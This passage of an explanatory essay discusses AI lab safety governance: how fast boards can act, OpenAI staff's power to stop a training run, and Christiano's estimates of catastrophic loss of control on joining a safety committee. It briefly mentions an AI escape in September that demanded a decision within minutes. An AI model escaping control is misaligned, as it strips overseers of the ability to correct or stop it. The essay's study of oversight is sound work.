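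The time available to decide varies widely. Directors had almost four weeks to consider Astra, which might be enough to read the evidence and question the people who produced it. The escape in September required a decision within minutes, faster than any board can meet. OpenAI's August rules therefore give on-call safety, security and research staff the power to stop a run. This is the deference to expertise that researchers found in reliable organisations, but it works only if those staff know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm, even though one on a large training run could be very expensive.

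Independence is the hardest of these to judge from outside. Six days after Astra's release, the committee's new member published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). In it, Christiano estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. Christiano calls these numbers subjective, and they apply to AI as a whole, not to OpenAI alone. The statement also says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting someone with that view to join the committee, since few chemical companies would invite such a critic of their industry onto a committee that can shut down their plants.

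However, Christiano is one member of a committee, and colleagues may see the risk differently. Christiano also wants people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult to apply to the committee itself. Companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves, as Aprill told Stokel-Walker, so if a motion to halt a model failed by one vote, the public might never find out.
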